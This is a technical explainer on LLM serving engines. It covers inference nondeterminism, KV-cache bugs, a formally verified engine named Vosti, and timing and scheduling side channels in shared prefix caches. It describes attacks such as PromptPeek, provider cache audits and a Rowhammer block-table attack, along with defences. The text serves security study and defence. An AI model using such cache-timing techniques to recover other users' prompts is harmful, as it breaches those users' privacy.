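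A run without warnings shows only that the run broke none of the rules. Many of the bugs require an unusual combination of events, such as a request being cancelled while the engine is moving cache blocks between machines, and the next request may be the first to produce that combination. KVGuard also depends on about 180 hooks in each engine's code, so it can miss accesses in a new kernel that lacks them. It doesn't check for hash collisions, in which two different prompts have the same fingerprint and the engine reuses the wrong cached prefix.

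### How other requests change the rounding

An engine without any of these bugs can still give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The model always picked the highest-scoring token, with no random sampling, but still produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

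Rounding can make a model answer the same request differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, the result rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. On a GPU, the order of addition often changes with the batch size. The resulting small difference in a logit can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal logits, and the model then generates the rest of the reply from the changed token.

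So Bob's answer depends on other users' requests even when the engine never gives him their data. This violates noninterference, but it probably reveals little more than how busy the server was.

A batch-invariant kernel avoids the problem by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a GPU may split the attention calculation over 1,000 cached tokens among several cores. If it makes four parts of 250 because four cores are free, the order of addition depends on the load. Thinking Machines instead fixes the part size at, say, 256 tokens, which always gives three parts of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

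Both vLLM and SGLang now have modes based on such kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the available attention programs. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that in such a system, one request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. Its method generates tokens with the fast kernels, then checks them and goes back if they differ from the reference result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another way to save time, which uses two decoding kernels that add numbers in the same order so the engine can switch between them without changing any bits.

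*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard kernels but fixes the shape of the computation that a protected request passes through. One version took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch. The method's guarantee holds when other users' prompts change but not when the batch size does, so the server has to reserve a fixed number of places in each batch and pad the unused ones.

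### A definition that covers the whole engine

Batch size is only one of the things that vary. The engine may also cut a prompt into different chunks or reuse a cached prefix in one run and recompute it in the next. Qin and colleagues therefore defined determinism for the engine as a whole and built Vosti to meet the definition. In simplified form:

> Suppose two reachable engine states have the same configuration, and each contains a request that the engine has just admitted. If the two requests have the same prompt and sampler state, their logits and tokens are bit-for-bit identical at every output position that both reach.

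The configuration is the model's weights, the number formats and everything else in the hardware and software that affects the computed values. The sampler state includes whatever determines the random choices. Besides the new request, a state may contain other users' requests at any stage and cached pages from requests that ended long ago.

This definition is close to output determinism, except that the admission of a request takes the place of the reset. The two states can have entirely different histories, and the observer sees only the new request's logits and tokens. The definition doesn't mention batches, chunks or caches, so a designer can't satisfy it by overlooking one of them.

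The phrase "that both reach" is necessary because one run may be further along than the other. If one has produced three tokens and the other five, the first three must match. The definition doesn't require either run to finish, so the engine still satisfies it even if an earlier user's request makes the engine stop answering Bob.

### What every cached entry must equal

The proof needs an invariant about the cache. Let fresh(x₀, …, xₚ) be the key and value vectors that the model would compute for token xₚ if it started with an empty cache and processed the tokens x₀ to xₚ. The invariant is:

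> For every token sequence x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ whose vectors the engine holds for a live request or keeps for reuse, and for every position p < n, the entry stored for position p equals fresh(x₀, …, xₚ) bit for bit at every layer.

The vectors for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if Alice's and Bob's requests begin with the same words, fresh gives the same vectors for those words in both. An engine that satisfies the invariant can therefore reuse Alice's cached page for Bob without changing his answer. The SGLang bug would break the invariant as soon as Bob's vectors replaced Alice's in block 0, because the cache would still list that block under "It is".

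Vosti follows several rules that make the invariant provable. One is that it matches prefixes exactly. Like vLLM, it uses hashes to find pages that might match, but it then compares the tokens, the page's position in the prompt and the page before it. Two prompts with the same hash therefore can't cause a wrong match.

It also forbids requests from writing to a page once that page is shared or registered in the cache. Requests write new vectors to private slots, and no two requests write to the same slot in one step. The scheduler looks for cached prefixes before it registers the pages that the current step will fill, so no request can reuse a page before it is filled.

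When memory runs short, Vosti evicts only pages that no request is using and that no other cached page follows. The second condition prevents a request from reusing vectors computed with different preceding text. Suppose page 7 holds "It is" and page 2 holds the words "my dog" that followed it. If the engine evicted page 7 first, it could refill that page with "I see" while page 2's recorded predecessor was still page 7. A request beginning "I see my dog" would then match both pages. Page 2's tokens, position and predecessor would all be correct, but its vectors would come from a prompt that began "It is".

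### Two requests that share a page

The central theorem is about a single engine step, in which the engine may process parts of many requests. Let Forward(h) be the logits the model computes for a token sequence h, starting with an empty cache.

> If the invariants hold before a step, they hold after it, and the logits that the step outputs for a request equal Forward(h), where h is the request's prompt followed by the tokens it had received before the step.

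Suppose again that a page holds two tokens and that each word is one token. Alice sends "The drug is safe" and Bob later sends "The drug costs more".

The cache starts empty, so the invariant about cached entries holds trivially. Alice's request then fills page 7 with the vectors for "The drug" and page 2 with those for "is safe". The kernels compute these vectors from an empty cache, so they equal the fresh vectors by definition, and her logits equal Forward applied to her prompt.

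When Bob's request arrives, the engine finds page 7, compares its tokens with his and attaches it to his request. By the invariant, page 7 contains fresh("The") and fresh("The", "drug"), the vectors his own prefill would have produced. The GPU uses them to compute the vectors for "costs more" and stores these in page 9. The inputs are the same as in a computation from an empty cache, so the new vectors and Bob's logits are also the same. The step writes only to page 9, so the entries in pages 7 and 2 stay correct.

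Alice's request ends, but its pages remain, and the invariant still applies to them even though nobody is using page 2. If the engine needs memory, it can evict page 2 but not page 7, because Bob's request is using page 7 and page 9 follows it. Later, someone else may send "The drug is safe". The engine reuses page 7 and recomputes the other two tokens, perhaps in a different page but with the same bits as before.

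Besides this per-step result, the definition requires the tokens to match. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler state have the same first logits. Sampling depends only on the logits and the sampler state, so it gives both requests the same token and the same new sampler state. Their token sequences therefore remain equal, and the same argument applies to the next output. Steps in which a request produces nothing don't affect its sequence. Verus checks the whole induction.

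### A kernel that returns the same bits in any batch

The argument so far depends on a kernel giving Bob's request the same result in any batch. The Verus proof assumes this by treating each kernel as an unknown function of one request's data. Qin and colleagues proved this property with a separate verifier for kernels written in Triton.

Matrix multiplication is the simplest example. A layer of the model multiplies a matrix that has one row for each token by a matrix of weights. Suppose Bob's token is row 37 of a batch, counting from 0, and each row has 4,096 numbers. The kernel divides the output into tiles, say 16 rows high. Row 37 falls into tile 2 at offset 5, because 37 = 2 × 16 + 5. If Bob's token were alone, it would be row 0 of tile 0. The verifier has to prove this contract:

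> If a row of the batch contains the same bits as a row processed alone, and the weights are the same, then the two output rows contain the same bits.

The contract places no conditions on the other rows, so they may contain anything that other users have sent.

In both runs, the kernel starts with a tile of zeros. If it processes 64 columns at a time, it needs 4,096 / 64 = 64 rounds. In each round, it multiplies the next piece of Bob's row by the matching weights and adds the result to the tile. The verifier pairs each round of one run with the same round of the other. The SMT solver Z3 checks that both runs have the same number of rounds and that each pair reads the same piece of the row and the same weights. The two tiles are equal at the start. If they are equal before a round, they are equal after it, because both runs apply the same operation to the same numbers. Both runs therefore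 store the same bits after the last round.

The verifier only has to show that the same operations happen in the same order on the same inputs, so it never has to calculate how sums are rounded. This works because Vosti sets tile sizes from the dimensions of the weights, not the number of rows. If a kernel split the 64 rounds between two cores for small batches and then added the two partial sums, its rounds would no longer pair up with those of the large batch, and the verifier would reject it.

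Attention is harder to verify because the kernel can process the same token in different ways. During prefill, the GPU processes the token together with later tokens of the prompt. During decode, it processes the token alone and reads the earlier ones from the cache, where they may be in different pages. The kernel uses a mask to hide later tokens, but prefill may still include extra rounds in which everything is hidden from this token. The verifier proves that such a round leaves the token's running totals unchanged. Qin and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode doesn't always have this property. With one of its attention programs, a fully hidden round can change a stored maximum from minus infinity to zero, which affects later rounding.

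### Tests against production engines

The 784 pairs of runs in which Qin and colleagues compared logits on each model fall into four groups:

- 296 compared a prompt on its own with the same prompt in batches of different sizes and orders.
- 90 compared prompts processed in chunks with the same prompts processed whole.
- 384 compared logits from decode with logits from a prefill of the same tokens.
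- 14 compared a cached prefix with a fresh computation.

Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. The table shows how many comparisons matched on Gemma3-4B when the production engines ran in their deterministic modes. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention software.

| Engine | Batches (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Decode and prefill (of 384) | Cached prefix (of 14) |
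|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

FA3 is part of the explanation. Gemma's local attention layers attend only to tokens within a limited distance back. In both production engines, FA3 uses the longest sequence in the batch to determine whether it has to apply this limit, and the result also affects how it divides the work. A long request from one user can therefore change the rounding in another user's request.

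Of these configurations, only SGLang with Triton had mismatches on Llama3.1-8B. It matched in every batch and chunk comparison but in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between decode and prefill.

These mismatches don't necessarily contradict the developers' claims. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which the developers have tested it, which include Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. LMSYS tested SGLang's mode by counting different outputs over 50 trials, in which the size and makeup of the batches varied, and found only one output in each case. It switched off prefix caching for Triton because support was incomplete, and the trials didn't compare decode with prefill. Each claim of determinism was true of the variations that the developers had tried, but didn't extend to cached prefixes.

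### Speed

On an NVIDIA H200, Qin and colleagues found that Vosti produced 1.36 to 3.19 times as many tokens per second during decode as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Vosti was slower than both vLLM and SGLang during prefill. The researchers attribute this partly to Vosti's smaller tiles, which suit decode better than prefill.

Another test simulated four users in long conversations with an AI agent. Each conversation began with 16,000 tokens, half of them already cached, and had six turns with 768-token replies. Vosti finished these conversations 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either engine's default mode. Decode took more than 90% of Vosti's time in this test. A service that reads long documents and gives short answers would spend more time on prefill and would probably get a worse result.

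### What the theorem guarantees

An attacker who sends requests to Vosti can only move it from one reachable state to another. If the proof's assumptions hold, Bob therefore gets the same logits and tokens as if he had been the engine's only user since it started. Alice's prompt can't affect them, whether her request finished an hour ago or is in the same batch as his.

The theorem applies only if Bob's request starts with the same sampler state in both cases. A server that drew each request's random seed from one shared generator would break this condition, because Bob's seed would depend on the number of earlier requests. The theorem also covers only the engine's output, so it wouldn't rule out a web server sending Bob's answer to Alice, as in the ChatGPT connection-pool leak.

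Several other properties are outside the theorem:

- **Erasure.** Alice's vectors stay in GPU memory after her request ends, and nothing in the definition requires the engine to overwrite them.
- **Timing.** The definition ignores when tokens arrive, so the timing channel through cached prefixes stays open.
- **Functional correctness.** Vosti's answers could be consistently wrong, like those of the engine that always returns zeros.
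- **Several GPUs.** Vosti runs on one. When a model is spread over several, they have to add up partial results, and the order of these additions needs its own proof.
- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In some designs an expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so other users' tokens can take the place that Bob's token needed.

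Many of the largest models use mixtures of experts and need several GPUs, so operators can rely only on tests for them. vLLM's developers say they have tested several mixture-of-experts models, and their mode adds the GPUs' partial results in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues found identical outputs in initial tests of their method on two GPUs.

### What the proof trusts

The engine has 14,043 lines of code and 64,952 lines of proof, which Verus checks in less than a minute. A reader who wants to rely on the result doesn't have to study the proof, but does have to trust the following:

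- **The specification.** The definition of determinism takes up 168 lines. Another 708 lines describe operations outside the proof, including the kernels and some calls to NVIDIA's software.
- **The verification tools.** These are Verus and the kernel verifier, which has 17,182 lines and no proof of its own.
- **The link between the two proofs.** Qin and colleagues translated the kernel contracts into Verus, and no program checks that the translation is right.
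- **The Triton compiler and the GPU.** The verifier examines a simplified form of the source code and assumes that the compiled kernel keeps the same operations and order. The researchers tested this on their own configurations.
- **Finite numbers.** The attention proof assumes that hidden entries contain no infinities or similar special values, because zero times infinity isn't zero. The engine doesn't check this as it runs.

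The assumption about the GPU can fail in practice. Qi and colleagues repeatedly ran the same request alone in its batch on an H100, using an attention routine from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and got different tokens. Vosti uses its own attention kernels, but these must also give the same result whenever they receive the same input.

A hardware attack can also break the guarantee. *BlockJack* (2026) describes corrupting an entry in an engine's block table so that one customer's request reads another customer's cached vectors. Its experiments included Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. The proof assumes the table keeps the values the engine wrote, so it does not cover an engine under this attack.

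Finally, the operator has to keep the configuration fixed for everything that writes to the cache. Vosti can match pages by their tokens because all of them come from one model on one GPU. Large services often share a cache among many servers, which may run different versions of a model. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines three components that connect vLLM to such a cache. In all three, the cache keys did not identify the adapter (a small set of extra weights for a particular task) used to compute an entry. A request could therefore match an entry's tokens exactly but receive vectors computed with a different adapter, which reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64 in one experiment.

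## Stopping shared caches from revealing earlier prompts

An engine such as Vosti gives the same answers with or without cached prefixes, but its timing can still reveal that somebody sent a particular prompt.

### What the first token reveals

Suppose the law firm's contract from the earlier example is 4,000 tokens long, and the server spends 20 milliseconds on fixed work for each request and 0.1 milliseconds on each prompt token it has to process. The stranger sends 4,010-token prompts and measures how long the first token of each reply takes to arrive.

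| Opening of the stranger's prompt | Tokens reused | Tokens processed | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches nothing in the cache | 0 | 4,010 | 421 ms |
| Matches the first half of the contract | 2,000 | 2,010 | 221 ms |
| Matches the whole contract | 4,000 | 10 | 21 ms |

As the middle row shows, the response time can reveal both whether somebody sent the contract and roughly where the stranger's version first differs from the firm's. Someone with an earlier draft could therefore find the first clause in the contract that the firm changed.

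In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the timing gap between a cache hit and a miss grows with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters, smaller on an H100 than on an older A100, and almost invisible under heavy load, when waiting in the queue takes longer than prefill. A tester who tries only a small model or a busy server could therefore miss the leak.

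The order of replies can leak the same information. SGLang has a scheduling policy that serves the waiting request with the longest cached match first, so a request that matches another user's cached prompt is served before requests that don't. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this effect in an attack called PromptPeek, which they tested against simulated users of Llama2-13B on an A100. The attacker was an ordinary client who knew the model's tokenizer and the server's scheduling policy.

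When the attacker knew a prompt's template, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the user's input to it in 99% of cases. It recovered an unknown template in 98% of cases and succeeded in 95% without any background knowledge. In one example, 60 requests were enough to reveal a user's gender, age, weight and height. Wu and colleagues reported the leak to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By the time of publication, ByteDance had acknowledged the leak and the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

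### An audit of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for shared caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. In half of the measurements, one account sent a prompt and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. In the other half, the second account sent a completely new prompt.

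If the provider doesn't share a cache between the two accounts, both sets of response times follow the same distribution. The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44 on the chat services.

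They detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared at least one model's cache among all customers. For most of the services that cached, a single response time separated cache hits from misses with an average precision of about 0.8. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

The researchers notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected model, which converts text into vectors. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI now limits sharing to one organisation, Azure to one subscription, Amazon Bedrock to one account and Google's Vertex AI to one project. Anthropic, which had limited sharing to an organisation, limited it to a workspace in February 2026.

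A negative result in such an audit is weak evidence that a provider has no cache. DeepSeek documented its cache and reported the number of cached tokens with each reply, but the audit found no difference in its response times. Other providers with negative results may also have had caches.

Gu, Li and colleagues also failed to reconstruct unknown prompts in their audit. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and every guess they sent could enter the cache and spoil later measurements. PromptPeek achieved its high success rates on a controlled server. The evidence from commercial services therefore shows that a stranger could check a guess about a prompt's long opening, but not that they could read arbitrary prompts. Prompts that fill a few blanks in a known template are probably at greater risk.

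### Caches that don't need an exact prefix

Some engines reuse the cached vectors for a passage wherever it appears in a prompt. *HijackKV* (2026) is about this kind of reuse. Gu, Li and colleagues did not test such caches but think they are likely to have similar timing leaks.

Position-independent reuse can also break the invariant behind Vosti's proof. Suppose the engine computed a passage's vectors inside Alice's prompt, where they depended on everything before the passage. If Bob's prompt contains the same passage after a different introduction, reusing those vectors lets Alice's introduction affect his answer, even with timing protection.

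A semantic cache returns a stored reply when a new question resembles an earlier one. A hit skips the model entirely, so the time difference is larger than with a shared KV cache. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reported timing leaks from both kinds of cache.

### Keeping requests or users apart

The strongest defence is to reuse nothing between requests. A request then takes equally long whether or not somebody sent the same text before, apart from the effects of server load. The extra computation is greatest in conversations, because the server has to process the whole history again at every turn. With the times in the contract example, ten turns that each add 1,000 tokens would need 1.2 seconds of prefill and fixed work in total with a cache, and 5.7 seconds without one.

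An operator can avoid much of this slowdown by allowing reuse only within one user's requests. vLLM supports this with a cache salt, an extra value that it includes when hashing a prompt's blocks. Two requests with different salts get different hashes for the same text, so neither can match the other's cache entries. vLLM's developers added the option after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, which describes this timing leak, but vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default.

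Salting is probably the easiest of the sharing defences to verify. The proof needs an invariant that a request matches only entries with its own salt, and an assumption that hashes don't collide. It also has to cover the front end that assigns the salts, because a client who could choose another user's salt would gain access to that user's cache. Users would still compete for the same memory. If Alice's cached prompt disappears sooner than usual, she can infer that others are busy, but not what they wrote.

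"One user" also needs a precise definition, because an intermediary may forward many customers' requests through a single account, which the provider treats as one user. According to a summary by the AI-testing company Promptfoo, *KeyPooling* observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway setups where the researchers had deliberately made customers share an account.

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow down model serving. Gu, Li and colleagues expect the slowdown to be small, since different users seldom send prompts with long matching openings. But Pennas and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30% of prefix reuse occurred between users. Both can be right, because an application that puts the same long instructions before every user's question creates far more sharing than a general chat service.

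*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that, on public prompts, separate caches raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46% for a model with 14 billion parameters. In another test, 64 users shared one sensitive prefix on Llama-3-8B. At 8 requests a second, the time was 88 milliseconds with separate caches and 86 with a shared cache. At 16 requests a second, the repeated prefill overloaded the GPU, and the time with separate caches rose to 1,858 milliseconds, compared with 542 for a shared cache.

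### Restricting only some prefixes

Selective sharing is meant to keep most of this speed by isolating only private text. SafeKV treats every new entry as private until a series of checks, some using language models, finds nothing sensitive in it. When Pennas and colleagues reimplemented SafeKV, it protected 96.95% of the prompts that contained secrets. It missed statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a medical condition without naming it. A prompt missed in this way is as exposed as it would be in an ordinary shared cache.

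CacheSolidarity tracks who reuses each cache entry and ignores what the text means. It records which user created each entry and flags the entry when another user reuses it. Users can then continue past the flagged entry only into entries they created themselves. Suppose Alice submits a form that begins "Customer name:", and Bob later submits the same form with his own name. Bob's request reuses the opening, so the system flags it. If Carol then guesses Alice's name, her request can reuse the opening but not the entry containing the name.

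CacheSolidarity kept time to first token within 5% to 10% of ordinary prefix caching on average. Compared with separate caches, it had up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency.

Pennas and colleagues also state a noninterference theorem, for which they print no proof. It compares two cache states that differ only in the data of entries the attacker doesn't own:

If the attacker's request hits neither its first entry nor any unflagged entry in either state, the attacker sees the same sequence of hits and misses in both states.

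Read literally, this theorem guarantees almost nothing. Reuse stops at the first mismatch, so a request that misses its first entry misses all the others too, and the two sequences are identical even if the system never flags anything. An attack on a form starts with a hit on the form's opening, so the theorem does not cover it. The researchers' discussion suggests they meant to exclude only secrets in the first entry, but that would require a different condition.

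The evidence for CacheSolidarity therefore comes from tests, in which it protected 96.12% of prompts containing secrets. In most of the failures, the attacker guessed the secret on the first try, before reuse had caused the system to flag the cache entry. An optional component switches the protection off when cache hits and misses look alike, for example under heavy load. Claims about a server that uses this component depend on the threshold the operator chose.

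### Mirage's bound on what timing reveals

Mirage shares the cache among all users and delays replies to hide cache hits. A gateway in front of the engine counts how many different continuations each account tries after a sensitive prefix. It doesn't delay the first, but if a second follows soon after, it starts delaying replies to that account's requests that begin with the prefix, so that a hit takes about as long as a slow miss. It delays every token of a reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the next few in a burst. It also randomises the order of replies to requests that arrive together. The GPU keeps working at full speed during these delays.

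The observer in Yan and Zhang's analysis is an ordinary client who can open accounts, send many requests at once and time every token of the replies. This client cannot read the server's memory, and the analysis leaves out token counts and leaks through hardware. Let H be the number of bits needed to specify the secret, N the number of requests that pass without delay, and δ a limit on how far the first-token times of hits and misses can differ once the gateway delays them. For an attacker who has to recover the secret without error, the main theorem reduces to:

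> The attacker needs at least N + (H − N) / δ requests.

This version assumes that a request without delay reveals at most one bit, whether it hit or missed the cache. Its exact response time can reveal more, as the contract example shows, in which case the bound is lower.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The gateway recognises the prefix as sensitive, counts all guesses under that same prefix, and has already started delaying replies when it handles the requests to which δ applies.
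- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about whether the request was a hit.
- The distributions of first-token times for delayed hits and misses differ by at most δ, measured as total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.

Yan and Zhang wrote the proofs by hand and report no machine-checked version. The proofs cover a mathematical model of the design, and no proof connects this model to the code they added to SGLang. A bug in the delay code could therefore reopen the leak even though the theorem remained true.

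They also estimated δ, using a classifier that tried to separate hits from misses. On a small model it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, which they converted to a δ of about 0.06. For a 20-bit secret and one request without delay, the theorem then gives a minimum of 1 + 19 / 0.06 requests, or 318. Another classifier scored 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, which converts to a δ of 0.26 and a minimum of 75 requests. Some of that score may be noise, but a better classifier could also raise δ.

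Neither number is enough by itself to stop a determined attacker. The theorem gives a minimum number of requests, but a real attack may need far more, so the test results are more encouraging than the bound. The table shows how often three published attacks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model with up to 10,000 guesses.

| Defence | Next token, from timing | Name and illness, from timing | Next token, from reply order |
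|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Separate caches | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cache salts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The server handled one request at a time in these tests, which made the leaks easier to see. On Llama-3-8B, a first visit to a sensitive prefix took 150 milliseconds with Mirage, and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. On public prompts, Mirage stayed within 1.5% of the undefended server's median. Under heavy load, it sustained about 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches.

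A patient attacker remains a concern because the gateway's count decays over time. With the default settings, an account that has just triggered the delay gets another free guess after about 138 seconds without activity. In an idealised test, an attacker who waited between guesses in this way succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang consider the test unrealistic because the engine would normally evict the victim's entry during such long waits. However, Pennas and colleagues report that some services keep cached prefixes for hours or days. An operator of such a service could set Mirage to delay even the first visit, though this would also slow replies for honest users.

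### Choosing what the reset claim permits

A specification that allows cached prefixes to persist has to state who may learn about them. If all users share a cache, the function D, which defines what may be released, must return the length of the cached match for every stranger's request. For the 4,000-token contract and blocks of 16 tokens, the match can have 251 different lengths, so a single request can reveal almost 8 bits. The specification therefore has to cap the number of requests.

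If each organisation has its own salt, the claim can exclude outsiders but must still list colleagues as possible observers, because an employee could test guesses about a confidential prompt from the chief executive. Giving each user their own salt reduces the list to that user. With CacheSolidarity or Mirage, the claim must also state how many guesses an observer gets before the protection starts. None of these defences erases the cached vectors, so anyone who can read the server's memory always belongs on the list.

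A specification that forbids any reuse after a request ends removes the whole benefit of prefix caching. Yan and Zhang cite earlier work in which caching reduced latency by up to 73%, so the same requests would take up to 3.7 times as long without it.

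## How much of a serving stack can be verified

Each proof described so far covers one layer of a computer, or part of one. A request to a language model passes through all the layers, from the web server down to the GPU's firmware. An operator who wants a theorem about the whole path needs to know how much work the missing proofs would take and which gaps they would still leave.

### The size of existing proofs

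The small operating-system kernel seL4 has the longest verification record. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly at the time of the first proof. That proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the assembly and the boot code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, estimate that the work took about 20 person-years over four years. The project has kept adding proofs since then, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* now gives a total of 1.3 million lines of proof.

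The table compares seL4 with Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, the serving engine Vosti and a small Arm hypervisor described in *Secure System Virtualization*. A dash means the project's own accounts cited here give no figure.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof | 7,500 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years | The C code follows its specification |
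| seL4 today | About 10,000 | 1.3 million | – | The same, plus machine code and information flow on some processors |
| Arm hypervisor | 4,529, of which 1,200 manage memory | 18,700 | 9 person-months, including design | Memory isolation |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | – | About 260,000 in December 2025 and 330,000 in 2026, including models | – | Isolation of virtual machines |
| Vosti | 14,043 | 64,952 | – | Equal prompts get equal answers |

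The ordinary software on a model server is far larger. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. The driver for AMD's GPUs accounts for several million of them, many of which are machine-generated lists of hardware registers. PyTorch, which many engines use for the model's arithmetic, has more than a million lines, and vLLM has hundreds of thousands.

### Why a ratio gives a poor forecast

Vosti has about 4.6 lines of proof for every line of engine code, while seL4's first proof had about 27 and its present proofs have about 130. At these ratios, a library of a million lines would need 4.6 million, 27 million or 130 million lines of proof. The first seL4 proof took one person-year for every 10,000 lines of proof. At that rate, the library would need between 460 and 13,000 person-years, a range too wide to plan with.

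The ratio of proof to code varies partly because projects count different things. The Arm hypervisor has 4 lines of proof per line of code counting all its code, but almost 16 counting only the code that manages memory. Amazon's total includes descriptions of the processor and of the required behaviour, which take up much of the proof's length according to NWQuantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, a copy of an Amazon post. Vosti's GPU kernels have 3,028 lines of code, 500 lines of specification and no lines of proof, because a solver does the proving, but Qin and colleagues first had to write a 17,182-line kernel verifier.

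The amount of proof needed depends at least as much on the property being proved as on the amount of code. seL4's proofs grew more than sixfold while the verified kernel grew by about a third, because the researchers proved more about the kernel and covered more kinds of processor.

Klein and colleagues looked for patterns that could predict the effort of verification. In seL4, the length of a specification grew in proportion to the length of the code, and working time grew in proportion to the length of the proof. But the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions in the statement it proved. If a statement with 10 definitions takes 50 lines to prove, one with 20 would take about 200. A later study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found this pattern in only about 50, although software proofs fitted it best. Klein and colleagues conclude that no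 formula can reliably predict effort from requirements. If the pattern does hold, splitting a system into parts with narrow interfaces should save a lot of work, because each statement then needs fewer definitions.

Concurrency makes verification harder in a way that line counts don't reflect. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) notes that the seL4 team changed the design of the original kernel and disabled concurrency inside it. The multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. A production serving engine can't avoid concurrency so easily, because it may move cache blocks between machines while users submit and cancel requests.

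It also matters whether the developers wrote the code with a proof in mind. Mulligan reports that Amazon's team did so from the first line. By contrast, researchers working on Microsoft's Hyper-V, a hypervisor of about 100,000 lines, took the code as it was. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that they needed up to three lines of annotation per line of code. The ratio for seL4 was higher, but it measures a different kind of work, because the seL4 team wrote by hand the proof steps that a solver filled in for Hyper-V. The same paper describes specification as the new bottleneck.

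Klein and colleagues estimate that verifying seL4 cost less than a traditional high-assurance certification would have, but about five times as much as developing embedded software with good ordinary engineering.

### Bugs in systems with proofs

Proofs have prevented bugs in the code they cover, but not in the code around it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through code review and testing, in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Many of the bugs were serious enough to crash servers or produce incorrect results.

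None of these bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to work together, although the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work. According to the paper, as quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system.

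A verified program needs a layer of other code to send packets or read files, and its proof assumes that this layer works. The specification can also be flawed. Lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain that a specification may promise too little or too much. For example, it may leave open whether the system is allowed to carry out one client's request twice. The notes recommend testing specifications and fuzzing interfaces (sending them many unusual inputs).

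The record of seL4 shows the same pattern. Its developers report on the seL4 website that since 2009, users and testers have found no functional defects in the verified code, but have found small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proof leaves out: the boot code and the assumptions about the hardware and compiler. This is the project's own account, but Fonseca and colleagues, who were outsiders, reached a similar result.

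A serving engine has many boundaries between verified code and the code around it. Vosti's verified engine calls its GPU kernels through Python, and a public service would add a web server, a tokenizer and an account database. The ChatGPT connection-pool leak happened in this kind of code, between the application and its data store. An operator with a verified engine should therefore put most of the testing effort into the surrounding code.

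### Specifications, hardware models and compilers

Further proofs don't correct a specification that describes the wrong behavior, so the seL4 developers test even their verified code to find out whether the kernel's interface does what they intended. A detailed specification grows with the code, and nobody can check hundreds of thousands of lines of it by eye. Klein and colleagues advise proving short properties about the long specification, as they did for confidentiality. Readers can then concentrate on the short properties, which the proof connects to the detailed specification.

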